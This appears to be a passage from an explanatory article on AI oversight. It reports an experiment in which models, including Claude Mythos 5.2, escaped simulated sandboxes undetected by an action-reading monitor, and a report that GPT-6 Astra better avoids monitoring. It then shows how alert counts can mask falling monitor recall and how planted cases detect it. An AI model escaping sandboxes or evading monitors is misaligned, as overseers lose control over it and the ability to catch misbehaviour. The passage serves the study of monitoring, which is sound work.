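In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

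The monitor may have missed more than 45% of attempts, because some of the other attempts may have failed without raising an alert. The 45% figure would also rise if a model got better at escaping, even if the monitor caught the same share of its attempts. Whatever the cause, more escapes got past the monitor. But it caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, perhaps because longer sequences gave it more evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

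OpenAI's agents have also changed since March. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is better at avoiding monitoring. Even if OpenAI had measured its monitor's recall precisely in March, it could not assume the same recall for agents running on the new model.

A company might not notice from its alerts that its monitor had started missing more misbehavior. If a new agent cut the monitor's recall from 90% to 60%, the imaginary company's weekly alerts would fall from 1,009 to 1,006, with six correct ones instead of nine. The counts would be the same if recall stayed at 90% and the agents misbehaved a third less often, so the company could wrongly conclude that its agents were behaving better.

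Planted cases can distinguish between these explanations if the company repeats the test whenever it changes the agent or the monitor, and updates the cases to match what the new agent can do. With about 100 cases per round, the company would usually detect a fall in recall from 90% to 75%, but would probably miss a fall to 85%.
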